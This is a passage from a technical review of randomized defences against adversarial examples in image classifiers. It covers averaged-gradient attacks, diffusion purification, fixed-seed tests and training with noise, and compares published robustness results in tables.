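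Averaging the gradient over many random draws takes the attacker more computing time. If the random error in a single-draw gradient is five times as large as the average gradient, averaging 100 draws reduces the error to half the size of the average, and 2,500 draws reduce it to a tenth. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, do not count this extra time as protection. In their view, making the same attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

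### Random defences under averaged attacks

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's design. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits on the attacker specified in each paper.

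One of the six was stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues. It works like dropout at prediction time, except that an activation's chance of being set to zero depends on its size. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only with attacks that take a single step along the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step and fixed a numerical fault in which dividing by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 (about 4/255) and to 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255).

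Xie and colleagues proposed resizing each ImageNet picture to a random size and placing it at a random position on a slightly larger black background. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of these combinations and left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". But an attacker needs only a sample of the combinations. Athalye and colleagues drew new ones at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0%.

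Guo and colleagues used several transformations, some of them both random and impossible to differentiate. One deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, and another rebuilds the picture from patches of clean photographs. Guo and colleagues considered the attacker's ignorance of the random draws "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". To attack these transformations, Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA applies the real transformation when computing the prediction, but uses a simple approximation when computing the gradient, often a function that leaves the picture unchanged. This reduced accuracy to 0% too.

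Athalye and colleagues also tested Dhillon and colleagues' activation pruning and Xie and colleagues' random resizing under a stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the network misclassifies the altered picture in all ten runs. Accuracy was still below 10% for activation pruning and 0% for random resizing, so the adversarial examples worked on almost every draw of the noise.

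Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences, although nearly all the designers had by then tested against attacks adapted to their own method. Several involved randomness. Mixup Inference blends the picture with other randomly chosen pictures, ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the rest, and a detector by Roth and colleagues adds noise to the picture and checks how the logits respond. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than those the designers had tried. They claim that nobody had shown the underlying ideas to work, but not that the ideas are worthless.

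They also found that combining a defence with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training cannot find adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them. This may explain why Eustratiadis and colleagues found, oddly, that adversarial training did not improve their learned-noise defence.

### Attacks that ignore the noise

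The usual explanation of these failures is that averaging gives the attacker the correct gradient. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested whether averaging was necessary by repeating five of the published attacks with one draw per step, which is plain PGD.

| Defence | Gradients per picture, with EOT | Success | Gradients per picture, without EOT | Success |
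|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues, random resizing | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues, activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues, k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues, noise-based detector | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

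Plain PGD never needed more gradients than the averaged attack, and against random resizing it needed 150 times fewer. Gao and colleagues attribute its success to running more steps and making them smaller. Their own settings show that this was necessary only for the last two defences. Against Guo and colleagues they made the steps smaller but took no more of them, and the other two defences fell without either change. (K-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in a layer, is a deterministic function, so its failure reveals little about random draws.)

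Plain PGD can succeed because a long attack averages out the noise over many steps. Suppose that raising one colour value increases the loss in 60% of draws and lowers it in the other 40%. Most of the steps cancel out, but after 100 steps the value has risen by 20 step lengths on average, with a random error of about 10. After 1,000 steps, the average rise is 200 and the error is only about 31. Small steps allow this drift to build up before the value reaches the limit.

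Gao and colleagues found the same with a simple defence that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Attacks using 50 gradients per picture fooled it on every picture, whether they took ten steps of five draws each or 50 steps of one draw each. Averaging helped the attack only when the noise was strong. Against randomized smoothing with $\sigma=0.5$ on ImageNet, attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class succeeded in 40.3% of cases with 100 steps of ten draws each, and in 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

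The smoothing result also limits the criticism, because networks trained with strong noise are evidently harder to attack than the earlier random defences. Even the better attack failed on about 60% of pictures at a limit of 8/255, although it had to produce one particular wrong class out of 1,000, which is harder than producing any error.

### Robustness that comes from errors

Gao and colleagues also argue that noise strong enough to disturb an attack protects the network only while it also lowers the network's accuracy. Training on noisy images restores accuracy by making the network's answers less sensitive to the noise. If the noise had no effect on its answers, the network would be as vulnerable to attack as it is without noise.

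They illustrate this with pictures that consist of a single number $x$. In class −1 the numbers scatter around −1, and in class +1 around +1, both with standard deviation 1. The classifier outputs the sign of $x$, and the attacker can move $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, which shifts each number to the right by 1 on average and also adds random variation.

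When $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the undefended classifier is right with probability $\Phi(1)=0.84$ without an attack and $\Phi(0.5)=0.69$ under attack. The noise moves the centres of the classes to 0 and 2 and widens their spread to $\sqrt2$. The classifier is now right more often on class +1, but only half the time on class −1, whose centre lies on the boundary. Retraining moves the boundary to 1, halfway between the new centres. A majority vote over many draws then removes the effect of the added spread and restores the original classifier.

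| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Noise added | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Retrained on noisy data | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Majority vote | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where adding noise produces a gain that then disappears. They prove for this setting that the protection strictly decreases as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the noise. But the gain appears only because the last column leaves out pictures that the noisy classifier already gets wrong. The share of all pictures classified correctly under attack, which is what robust accuracy usually means, falls from 0.69 to 0.61 when the noise is added and recovers as the classifier learns to ignore it. By that measure the noise never gave any protection, which is worse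 for the defence than the trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe.

The result depends on the size of the attack. With $\varepsilon=1.5$, the classifier correctly labels 31% of attacked inputs without noise and 36% after retraining with noise. As in the margin calculation for learned noise, a random disturbance sometimes undoes a successful attack, but the classifier still misclassifies most attacked inputs.

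To test the idea on photographs, Gao and colleagues used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a ResNet-34 that classified 96.9% of unaltered pictures correctly. They protected it with up to six transformations from BaRT, a defence that applies a random sequence of distortions chosen from 25. The full version of BaRT had withstood attacks for three years before Sitawarin and colleagues broke it with a complicated attack. Each prediction was a majority vote over 500 runs. After training on transformed pictures, the network's accuracy rose above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose, to nearly 100%. The network therefore had almost no robust accuracy by either definition.

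For Gaussian noise the pattern was similar but weaker. Before the network was trained on noisy pictures, attacks aimed at a chosen class almost never worked at $\sigma=0.3$ or above, but afterwards they worked much more often. Part of this change is probably an artefact, because a network that cannot recognise noisy pictures is also hard to steer towards a particular class. More importantly, the comparison is between a noisy network before and after this training. It shows that the network's earlier failure to recognise noisy pictures had looked like robustness, but not that the trained network is as vulnerable as one without noise.

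The theorem covers only a boundary between two Gaussian classes on a line, where noise cannot help the classifier learn anything useful. Training a real network with noise can change which features it relies on. The theorem's example has no features to choose from, so it cannot rule out the gains that Eustratiadis and colleagues or Dapello and colleagues attribute to better weights.

### Repeated attempts

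Randomness can also make a network easier to fool. If the network classifies an altered picture correctly with probability $p$ on each run, and the attacker submits the same picture $N$ times, the chance that every answer is correct is $p^N$. With $p=0.99$ and 100 attempts, this is 0.37. The attacker doesn't need gradients or any further search. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

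An attacker can gain by resubmitting the same altered picture to a random network, but not to a deterministic one. Suppose a random network always classifies 90% of altered pictures correctly and classifies the other 10% correctly half the time. Its accuracy on a single attempt is 95%, but it gets only about 90% of the pictures right on all of ten attempts. If it reused one set of random numbers, it would get about 95% of the pictures right however many times the attacker resubmitted them.

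Lucas and colleagues measured this effect for randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture, divided the answers into groups, and counted each group's majority answer as one prediction. Even with groups of 100, the share of pictures that survived every attempt fell below that of the fixed-noise version as attempts increased. Larger groups reduced the problem because they leave fewer pictures with an uncertain outcome.

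The comparison somewhat overstates the deterministic network's robustness, because a real attacker whose picture fails would submit a different one. A deterministic network also has a weakness, since a picture that fools it once will fool it every time. Repeated attempts matter most when the attacker needs only one success and loses little by failing, as when someone tries to get a forbidden image past an upload filter.

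The same arithmetic affects how researchers report robustness. If an altered picture has $p=0.5$, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all of ten attempts, a 50% chance of succeeding in a single attempt, and a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Reported accuracy on such pictures could therefore fall almost anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on which of these counts as a successful attack. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a random defence, asks for attacks to be judged against the average prediction $F$. It criticises both attackers and defenders for estimating $F$ from only one draw or from 10 to 30, since a noisy estimate can make an attack appear to succeed when the average prediction is still correct.

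### One seed for every picture

If keeping the random draws secret protected a network, revealing them should remove the protection. Lucas and colleagues tested this by resetting the random number generator to the same seed before every prediction, so the attack and the final classification used the same noise.

With a fixed seed, smoothing lost no measured robustness once each vote used about five noisy copies. This shows that the draws don't have to be secret or new each time. It doesn't show that the noise is useless, because a fixed seed still leaves the averaging in place. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothing certificate no longer holds when the seed is fixed, because an attacker can optimise against the known noisy copies instead of the whole distribution.

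A defence by Grathwohl and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison because it uses only one noisy copy of the image, so there is no averaging. It adds noise once, then repeatedly adjusts the image to make it more typical of the training data, according to the classifier's own scores. The fixed and random versions were still almost equally robust, so the limited protection the defence gave came from the adjustment.

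The third defence was diffusion purification, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022 as DiffPure. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures step by step. DiffPure first mixes the input with Gaussian noise,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is closer to zero the more noise the defender chooses. The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally along with the attacker's changes, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. With fresh noise each time, accuracy under PGD was 88%. With one fixed seed it was 67%, and with two alternating seeds 83%. Three seeds were enough to match the original.

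Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the purification rather than the randomness. Still, the random draws added 21 points, a much larger effect than in the other two defences. The random version's 88% is also suspiciously high. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered pictures is 89.26%. The attack therefore had hardly any effect on the random version, and a comparison between fixed and random noise is informative only if the attack works.

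### Stronger attacks on diffusion purification

Attacking DiffPure is difficult partly because the purifier runs a large network many times, and an exact gradient has to pass back through every run. The original evaluation approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory, and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, this approximation can make a defence look more robust than it is. The table lists later results at the usual limit of 8/255, though Lucas and colleagues do not state theirs. The implementations of the purifier also differ.

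| Test on CIFAR-10 | Attacker knows the noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, original evaluation | no | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack* | no | 46.88% |
| Liu and colleagues, average of 10 draws | no | 55.96% |
| Yuezhang and Wei, averaged draws | no | 59.3% |
| Lucas and colleagues, one seed | yes, at least the initial noise | 67% |
| Yuezhang and Wei, one seed | yes | 23.7% |

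*DiffAttack* (2023) removed about 24 points of the reported accuracy without knowing the random draws. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite two other re-evaluations that found nearly the same accuracy, 46.84% and 45.83%. In their own test, fixing the noise for both attack and prediction lowered accuracy from 71.9% under single-draw PGD to 23.7%. On ImageNet, with BPDA and a perturbation limit of 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

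The difference between this 23.7% and the 67% of Lucas and colleagues may exist because some noise stayed random in their test. They describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but common versions of the purifier also add noise at every denoising step. Liu and colleagues found that a purifier with random denoising steps kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial noise, and lost most of it only when the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising. A purifier with deterministic denoising steps lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise. If Lucas and colleagues fixed only the initial noise, as their description suggests, the remaining noise still protected the purifier from the attack.

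Yuezhang and Wei also explain why purification still gives some protection when all the noise is fixed. They took many slightly altered copies of a picture, at an average distance of about 1.0 from their centre, and purified them with the same noise. This reduced the average distance to 0.24. Purification shrinks an attacker's change in the same way, so the change is less likely to reach the classifier's decision boundary. Because this effect is deterministic, the attacker cannot average it away. More noise strengthened the compression and raised accuracy under a fixed-seed attack from 8.6% with 50 noise steps to 35.3% with 150.

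Purification does not restore the original picture. It increased the average distance between an attacked CIFAR-10 picture and the original from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of this movement comes from the random draws, which affect the output about 170 times as much as the attacker's changes.

### What averaging cannot reach

Diffusion purification is the hardest case for the claim that an attacker can average the noise away. Yuezhang and Wei found a correlation of only 0.08 between the changes that attacks made for two different seeds make to an image, and 0.17 between those of an expectation over transformation (EOT) attack and an attack made for one particular seed. They therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, made for the average of many networks and used on just one.

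In a rough model, the best attack for each seed is a vector of fixed length, and any two of these vectors have correlation $\rho$. The average over infinitely many seeds then has correlation $\sqrt\rho$ with each vector, or about 0.29 for $\rho=0.082$. More draws should therefore make EOT stronger, as Yuezhang and Wei also expect, but no amount of averaging can reproduce the attack for a known seed.

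Yuezhang and Wei nevertheless go too far when they attribute all the robustness that disappears with a fixed seed to gradient masking. The term fits if the attack has missed an altered picture that fools the purifier on most draws. If each draw has its own adversarial examples and they rarely coincide, no such picture exists, and an attacker who doesn't know the draw is at a real disadvantage. The attacks that reached about 46% without the seed show that part of the gap was masking. Nobody has established whether the remaining gap, from 46% to 24%, is masking too.

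A defender who relies on this disadvantage has to keep the draws secret, but Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker might learn the seed or state of the random number generator. The defender also has to answer from one or a few passes, because averaging many would make the prediction converge to $F$, the function that EOT attacks. Answers from a single pass vary, however, so an attacker can try again. The defender therefore has to trade secrecy against stability, although a fixed-noise defence at least avoids the problem of repeated attempts.

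More recent attacks have not settled how robust purifiers are, partly because the attacks require so much computation. *Keep It Real* reports a small 2025 test in which an attack with approximate gradients did no damage to a diffusion purifier, but PGD with gradients through the whole defence reduced accuracy to an average of 28.1% on 64 images that the system had initially classified correctly. The PGD attack took two days on two data-centre GPUs. *NADD* tests its defence on 512 images with 20 draws per step. *FlowPure* (2025), which proposes another purifier, says that researchers have frequently overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

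Purifiers also fail under other kinds of change. DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues, alters a picture with smooth, broad patterns and limits how different it looks rather than how far each colour value moves. Diffusion models have trouble removing such patterns because natural pictures contain them too. In *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though it averaged over only 20 draws. The noise in these purifiers therefore offers little protection when one change works across most draws, although TARO's own purifier was considerably more robust.

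In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their work, Gao and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from the same condition. They found no evidence that random pre-processing helps against white-box attackers, but they make an exception for smoothing used to certify robustness and accept that noise hinders attackers limited to a few queries. They suggest choosing at random between separate parts of a task that a network can solve independently, instead of disturbing the whole input. For example, a system that detects spoken keywords could use a different band of frequencies each time. An attack on one band would do little to the others, so the attacker would have to defeat all of them within the same limit. This is a proposal for research, and it depends on each part containing enough information to give the right answer on its own.

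## What produces the measured gains

Suppose a network with noise classifies 50% of attacked pictures correctly, and the same design without noise only 5%. Three explanations are possible. The attacker may have computed the attack with one set of random draws while the network classified the result with another, so the attack changed the picture in slightly the wrong direction. Training with noise may have produced weights that are harder to attack. Or averaging over the noise may have made the network a smoother function, with fewer adversarial examples close to each picture.

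Two experiments help distinguish these explanations. One switches the noise off after training, for both the attack and the prediction. The other keeps the noise on and lets the attacker average over more noise samples at every step.

| Source of the gain | Noise switched off | Attacker averages more draws |
|---|---|---|
| Attack computed on other draws | gain disappears | gain shrinks towards zero |
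| Weights changed by training | gain remains | gain remains |
| Averaging smooths the function | gain disappears | gain remains |

A real network can combine all three, so the size of each change matters. Switching the noise off can understate what the weights contribute, because the later layers were trained on noisy activations. Results so far differ between designs. With the noise off, VOneNet kept more than half of its gain under attack, while the feature-statistics module of Wang and colleagues lost nearly all of its own.

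### Attacks computed on a different draw

Däubener and Fischer calculate how far a misdirected attack has to go. Take the network as sampled for the prediction. Let $m$ be its margin, the score of the true class minus the score of a rival, and let $g$ be the gradient of that margin with respect to the picture. If the attack moves at an angle $\alpha$ to the direction in which the margin falls fastest, it reaches the decision boundary after a distance of

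$$r=\frac{m}{\lVert g\rVert\cos\alpha}$$

With a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, a perfectly aimed attack needs a length of 0.5 to reach the boundary. An attack aimed 60 degrees off needs a length of 1, so with a limit of 0.8 the first attack would succeed and the second would fail. An attack aimed 90 degrees or more off never reaches the boundary, whatever its length.

The formula is exact only for linear classifiers. On a Bayesian network for Fashion-MNIST, the share of images it predicted would survive an attack was close to the measured accuracy when attacks were small. Däubener and Fischer also prove a version for curved functions, but it was too conservative to be useful and gave almost no guarantees for larger attacks.

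They then varied how many draws the attacker averages, from 1 to 100 and in some cases 1,000. The networks had random weights, noisy inputs or dropout, and most of the attacks took a single step. As the number of draws rose, accuracy under attack fell and the attack direction moved closer to the best one. PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy further and showed the same pattern. These results fit the first row of the table.

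To see how much misdirection can be worth, take again a network whose single-draw gradient has a random error five times as long as the average gradient. If the network is locally linear, an attack that averages $S$ draws needs to be $\sqrt{1+25/S}$ times as long as one that follows the exact average gradient:

| Draws averaged by the attacker | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length needed, relative to an exact attack | 5.1 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 1.01 |

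A test with one draw would make this network look five times as robust as it is, while a test with 1,000 draws would measure its robustness almost exactly.

The number of draws the defender averages has much less effect. Däubener and Fischer fixed the attack at 100 draws and varied the number per prediction. The "infinite mixture" below has the same random-weight architecture as the Bayesian network, but its training objective leaves its predictions more variable.

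| Accuracy under attack, by draws per prediction | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network (Fashion-MNIST) | 35.8% | 36.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture (Fashion-MNIST) | 44.7% | 47.1% | 47.2% | 48.0% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 (Fashion-MNIST) | 40.6% | 40.6% | 39.9% | 39.7% |
| Dropout, rate 0.6 (CIFAR-10) | 47.2% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

One might expect more draws per prediction to help the attacker, because both sides then come closer to the same average network. They don't, because two effects cancel. The gradient of a single draw is long and points well away from the attack direction, while an averaged gradient is shorter and points closer to it. The product $\lVert g\rVert\cos\alpha$ is the slope of the network along the attack direction $u$. Since the attacker chose $u$ without knowing the prediction's draws, the expected slope is

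$$E[g\cdot u]=E[g]\cdot u$$

and this does not depend on how many draws the prediction averages.

The same equation also weakens Däubener and Fischer's argument that even infinitely many attack draws cannot fully remove the effect of the noise, since the prediction remains random and the angle stays above zero. In the example, the angle to a single-draw prediction would stay at about 79 degrees, but the expected slope along the attack direction would equal the length of the average gradient, which is the steepest slope of the deterministic average network $F$. On average, the attacker does no worse than by attacking $F$ directly. They are at a disadvantage only compared with someone who knows the coming draw and could use a perturbation about a fifth as long.

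So misdirection gives little protection against a patient attacker, at least when the network is close to linear. Diffusion purifiers are far from linear, so the attacker's not knowing the noise draw may matter more for them.

Some of the differences between the networks must have another source. Raising the dropout rate from 0.3 to 0.6 increased accuracy under attack from 42.8% to 47.0%, with 100 draws on each side. It also shortened the average gradient from 0.071 to 0.060, so the average network became less steep. In both random-weight networks, the softmax predictions were very confident, which can make the gradients of the cross-entropy loss vanish. This may partly explain the infinite mixture's lead over the Bayesian network.

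### How noise in training changes the weights

Noise can affect a network permanently by changing what training rewards. The classic result comes from Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, who wanted networks to generalise better and was not concerned with attacks. Consider a network with one output $y(x)$ and target $t$, trained on squared error with independent noise $\xi$ of variance $\eta^2$ on every input. For small noise,

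$$y(x+\xi)\approx y+\nabla y\cdot\xi+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\,\xi$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $y$. Subtracting the target, squaring and averaging over the noise removes the terms that are linear in $\xi$ and leaves

$$E\big[\tfrac12(y(x+\xi)-t)^2\big]\approx\tfrac12(y-t)^2+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(\lVert\nabla y\rVert^2+(y-t)\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)\Big)$$

Bishop's main step is to drop the term with second derivatives. With plenty of data, a flexible network learns to output the average target for each input, up to an error of order $\eta^2$. At that solution $y-t$ averages to nearly zero, so the term contributes only at order $\eta^4$. The printed formula mistakenly halves this term, but that doesn't affect the result because the term is dropped. This leaves a penalty of $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\lVert\nabla y\rVert^2$, so training with small input noise is equivalent to training without noise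 while penalising the squared gradient.

In a linear network $y=wx$, zero-mean input noise $\xi$ with variance $\eta^2$ adds $w\xi$ to the output and raises the average loss by exactly $\tfrac12\eta^2w^2$. Training with noise therefore produces smaller weights wherever the data permit, and the weights stay small after the noise is removed.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, for which Bishop derives a similar penalty. With two classes, a logit $z$ and a probability $p$, it can be written as

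$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla z\rVert^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$, which also appears in the penalty for noise in hidden layers, is close to zero when the network is confident. Such a network can therefore have a steep logit with almost no penalty, which is a weakness if the aim is to resist attacks.

A more recent training method confirms that noise can flatten a network's loss without averaging at prediction time. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* describes a training loss that penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for a clean picture and for copies with randomly varying noise levels. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had smaller loss gradients and less curvature around the validation pictures than a network with standard training. It also beat adversarial training and several data-augmentation methods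 by 4.2% to 18.4% on pictures with digital noise. However, these corruptions were not optimised against the network, and attacks are much harder to resist.

### Why random noise is weaker than worst-case training

Training noise can be much larger than an attack without being a harder test, because it spreads over all the dimensions of the input. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of the 3,072 values has a typical length of $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5, which is eleven times the usual $\ell_2$ limit for attacks. Along any one direction, however, its standard deviation is only 0.1.

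A locally linear network responds only to the part of an input change that lies along its gradient. An attack of length 0.5 can lie entirely in that direction. The same distance is five standard deviations of the noise, which the noise reaches about once in 3.5 million draws. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, an attack can reach 1.74 along the gradient, or more than 17 standard deviations, if all the gradient's entries have the same size.

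Suppose the logit has a slope of 10 and the margin is 4. The noise typically shifts the logit by 1 and causes an error in about three of every 100,000 draws, so training has almost no errors to correct. The attack of length 0.5 shifts the logit by 5 and succeeds every time. Adversarial training would apply that shift at every step until the network reduced the slope or widened the margin.

Using much more noise is not a good solution. To have a standard deviation of 0.5 along the gradient, the noise needs the same standard deviation on every colour value. Noise that strong hides much of the picture and greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, as it does in randomized smoothing.

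In a control experiment in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network trained on images in which every pixel was randomly raised or lowered by the full amount allowed to the attacker still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.3%. When the random changes could be any size up to that amount, the error rate was 90.4%. The paper describes adversarial training as a search for the hard cases among possible noisy inputs, and random sampling rarely finds them.

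### A network that trains with noise and runs without it

In *May the Noise be with you*, Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023) nevertheless report that training with noise can replace training on adversarial examples. They add Gaussian noise after the first layer's weighted sums, use formulas instead of sampling to track its distribution through the network, and remove the noise after training. They report that the deterministic network is then about as robust as an adversarially trained one, and that more training noise makes it more robust.

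Their loss treats each output as Gaussian, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. It combines the squared error of the means with a reward for the probability that the true class $k$ scores above each of the other $n-1$ classes:

$$L=\text{squared error}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq k}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\sigma_i^2}}\right)$$

(In the paper's final formula the two means are the wrong way round, which would reward wrong answers. This is presumably a misprint.)

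Arous and colleagues propagate noise through the network in a way that raises doubts about what the noise does. They replace the average output of each ReLU with its most likely value, so the means are the same as in a network without noise. They also state that the output variances depend only on the size of the injected noise, not on the weights. In a real network, a layer with weights $(3,4)$ multiplies the standard deviation of independent noise by five, and one with weights $(0.3,0.4)$ halves it. If the code follows the paper's description, both layers get the same output variance during training, and the gradient penalty that Bishop derived is missing.

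The noise level would then only determine how far training keeps widening the margin. With a standard deviation of 0.1 on each output, a margin of 0.5 already gives the true class a 99.98% chance of scoring higher than a given rival, so widening it further would barely reduce the loss. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 64%, so widening the margin would still reduce the loss noticeably. Wider margins might make the network more robust, but a designer could get them from an ordinary loss function without noise.

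Because the finished network is deterministic, an attacker can compute its exact gradient, so any robustness it has cannot come from misdirecting the attack. The standard version of AutoAttack is therefore an easy way to test the claim that the network is as robust as an adversarially trained one. That result would be surprising after the 2014 control experiments, so the claim needs both this test and an independent repetition.

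### What averaging adds

Averaging over noise can help where the decision boundary is irregular, though it does not move a flat boundary. Suppose a network answers "cat" everywhere near a picture except in a thin slab 0.02 wide, where it answers "dog". An attacker who finds the slab has an adversarial example. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, at most 8% of the noisy copies fall inside the slab, so the majority vote is "cat" even for an input in the slab.

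Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, provide a useful test because their method averages without retraining. Stochastic resonance is a technique from signal processing that recovers detail lost to coarse measurement by disturbing a signal in several ways and averaging the results. Here the disturbances are small shifts of the picture:

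1. Shift the picture by every whole number of pixels up to $d$, both horizontally and vertically, which gives $N=(2d+1)^2$ copies.
2. Compute the features of each copy.
3. Shift the features back so that they line up with the original picture.
4. Average them and pass the result to the rest of the network.

Despite the name, their implementation runs through every shift in a fixed list (9 for $d=1$ and 49 for $d=3$) instead of drawing shifts at random. With no random draws to misjudge and no change to the weights, any real gain must come from the averaging.

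Lao and colleagues attribute the benefit to cancellation. If an attack disturbs the features of the $N$ copies in unrelated ways, averaging them reduces the typical disturbance to $1/\sqrt N$ of its size in a single copy, or a third for nine copies. This is plausible when the attacker ignores the shifts. An attacker who accounts for them can look for a change that disturbs all the copies alike. If the disturbances have a correlation of 0.5, averaging nine copies reduces their typical size only to 75%, and if they are identical, averaging does not reduce it at all.

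The method's results on CIFAR-10 show both effects. Lao and colleagues applied the method to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and gave their adaptive attacker access to every shifted copy and its gradients.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 steps | Ensemble of attacks | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without averaging | 46.37% | 45.90% | 44.11% |
| With averaging, attacker ignores it | 55.17% | 53.68% | 49.78% |
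| With averaging, attacker includes it | 52.39% | 50.95% | not reported |

Under the ensemble of attacks, the gain falls from 7.8 to 5.1 points when the attacker accounts for the averaging. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 49.78% without accounting for it, and an adapted version might reduce accuracy further. Accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed (85.02% without averaging and 84.93% with it). Most of the network's robustness comes from adversarial training, but averaging seems to add a modest gain that does not depend on secrecy. This fits the finding that randomized smoothing kept its measured robustness with a fixed seed.

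### An oscillating network with and without randomness

The highest recent score for a random network without adversarial training comes from Oscillatory Predictive Learning, the method that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* introduced in September 2026. Its basic units are oscillators. Each one is an arrow of length one that can point in any direction in a plane, and the network has 64 of them at every location in its feature map. At each step, an arrow $x_i$ turns according to

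$$x_i\leftarrow \mathrm{norm}\Big(x_i+\gamma\big[\Omega_i x_i+P_i\big(y_i+\textstyle\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\big)\big]\Big)$$

The term $\Omega_i x_i$ is a learned rotation, $y_i$ is the influence of the picture, and the sum is the influence of neighbouring arrows. $P_i$ keeps only the part of these influences at right angles to the arrow, and "norm" restores the arrow's length to one. The network has three blocks of three such steps each. Its randomness comes from the arrows' starting directions.

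The developers propose that neighbours can pull a disturbed arrow back into line, so a small attack has less effect. Before learning any labels, the network also learns to predict one altered version of a picture from another. The developers estimate that training took 358 times less computation than it did for the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ limit 8/255 | Oscillators alone | With predictive pretraining |
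|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 84.99% | 86.81% |
| AutoAttack for random models, 20 draws | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 draws | not reported | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | not reported | 81.81% |
| Adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.31% under the same version of AutoAttack, and predictive pretraining didn't improve its score (0.17%). The oscillators therefore matter, but we can't tell from these figures whether they make the network robust or the attacks ineffective.

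Some of the developers' checks rule out simple failures. Averaging over 20 draws makes it unlikely that the score comes only from noisy gradients. More PGD steps lowered accuracy, from 79.80% with ten steps to 76.10% with 100, so the attack was still making progress. Square Attack did less damage than the attacks with gradients, which is the normal order. (It is a weak check on a random network, though, since it keeps or rejects each change by comparing scores that the noise also affects.)

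The last row of the table is more troubling. The ResNet-50 examples were made without any information about the oscillating network, yet they lowered its accuracy six points further than AutoAttack did with full access. The developers take the order of the Square Attack and AutoAttack results as evidence that the gradients are informative. By the same reasoning, the ResNet-50 result is evidence that they are not. The developers acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. An attacker who tried both AutoAttack and the ResNet-50 examples on each picture would reduce accuracy to between about 60% and 71%, depending on how much the two sets of failures overlap.

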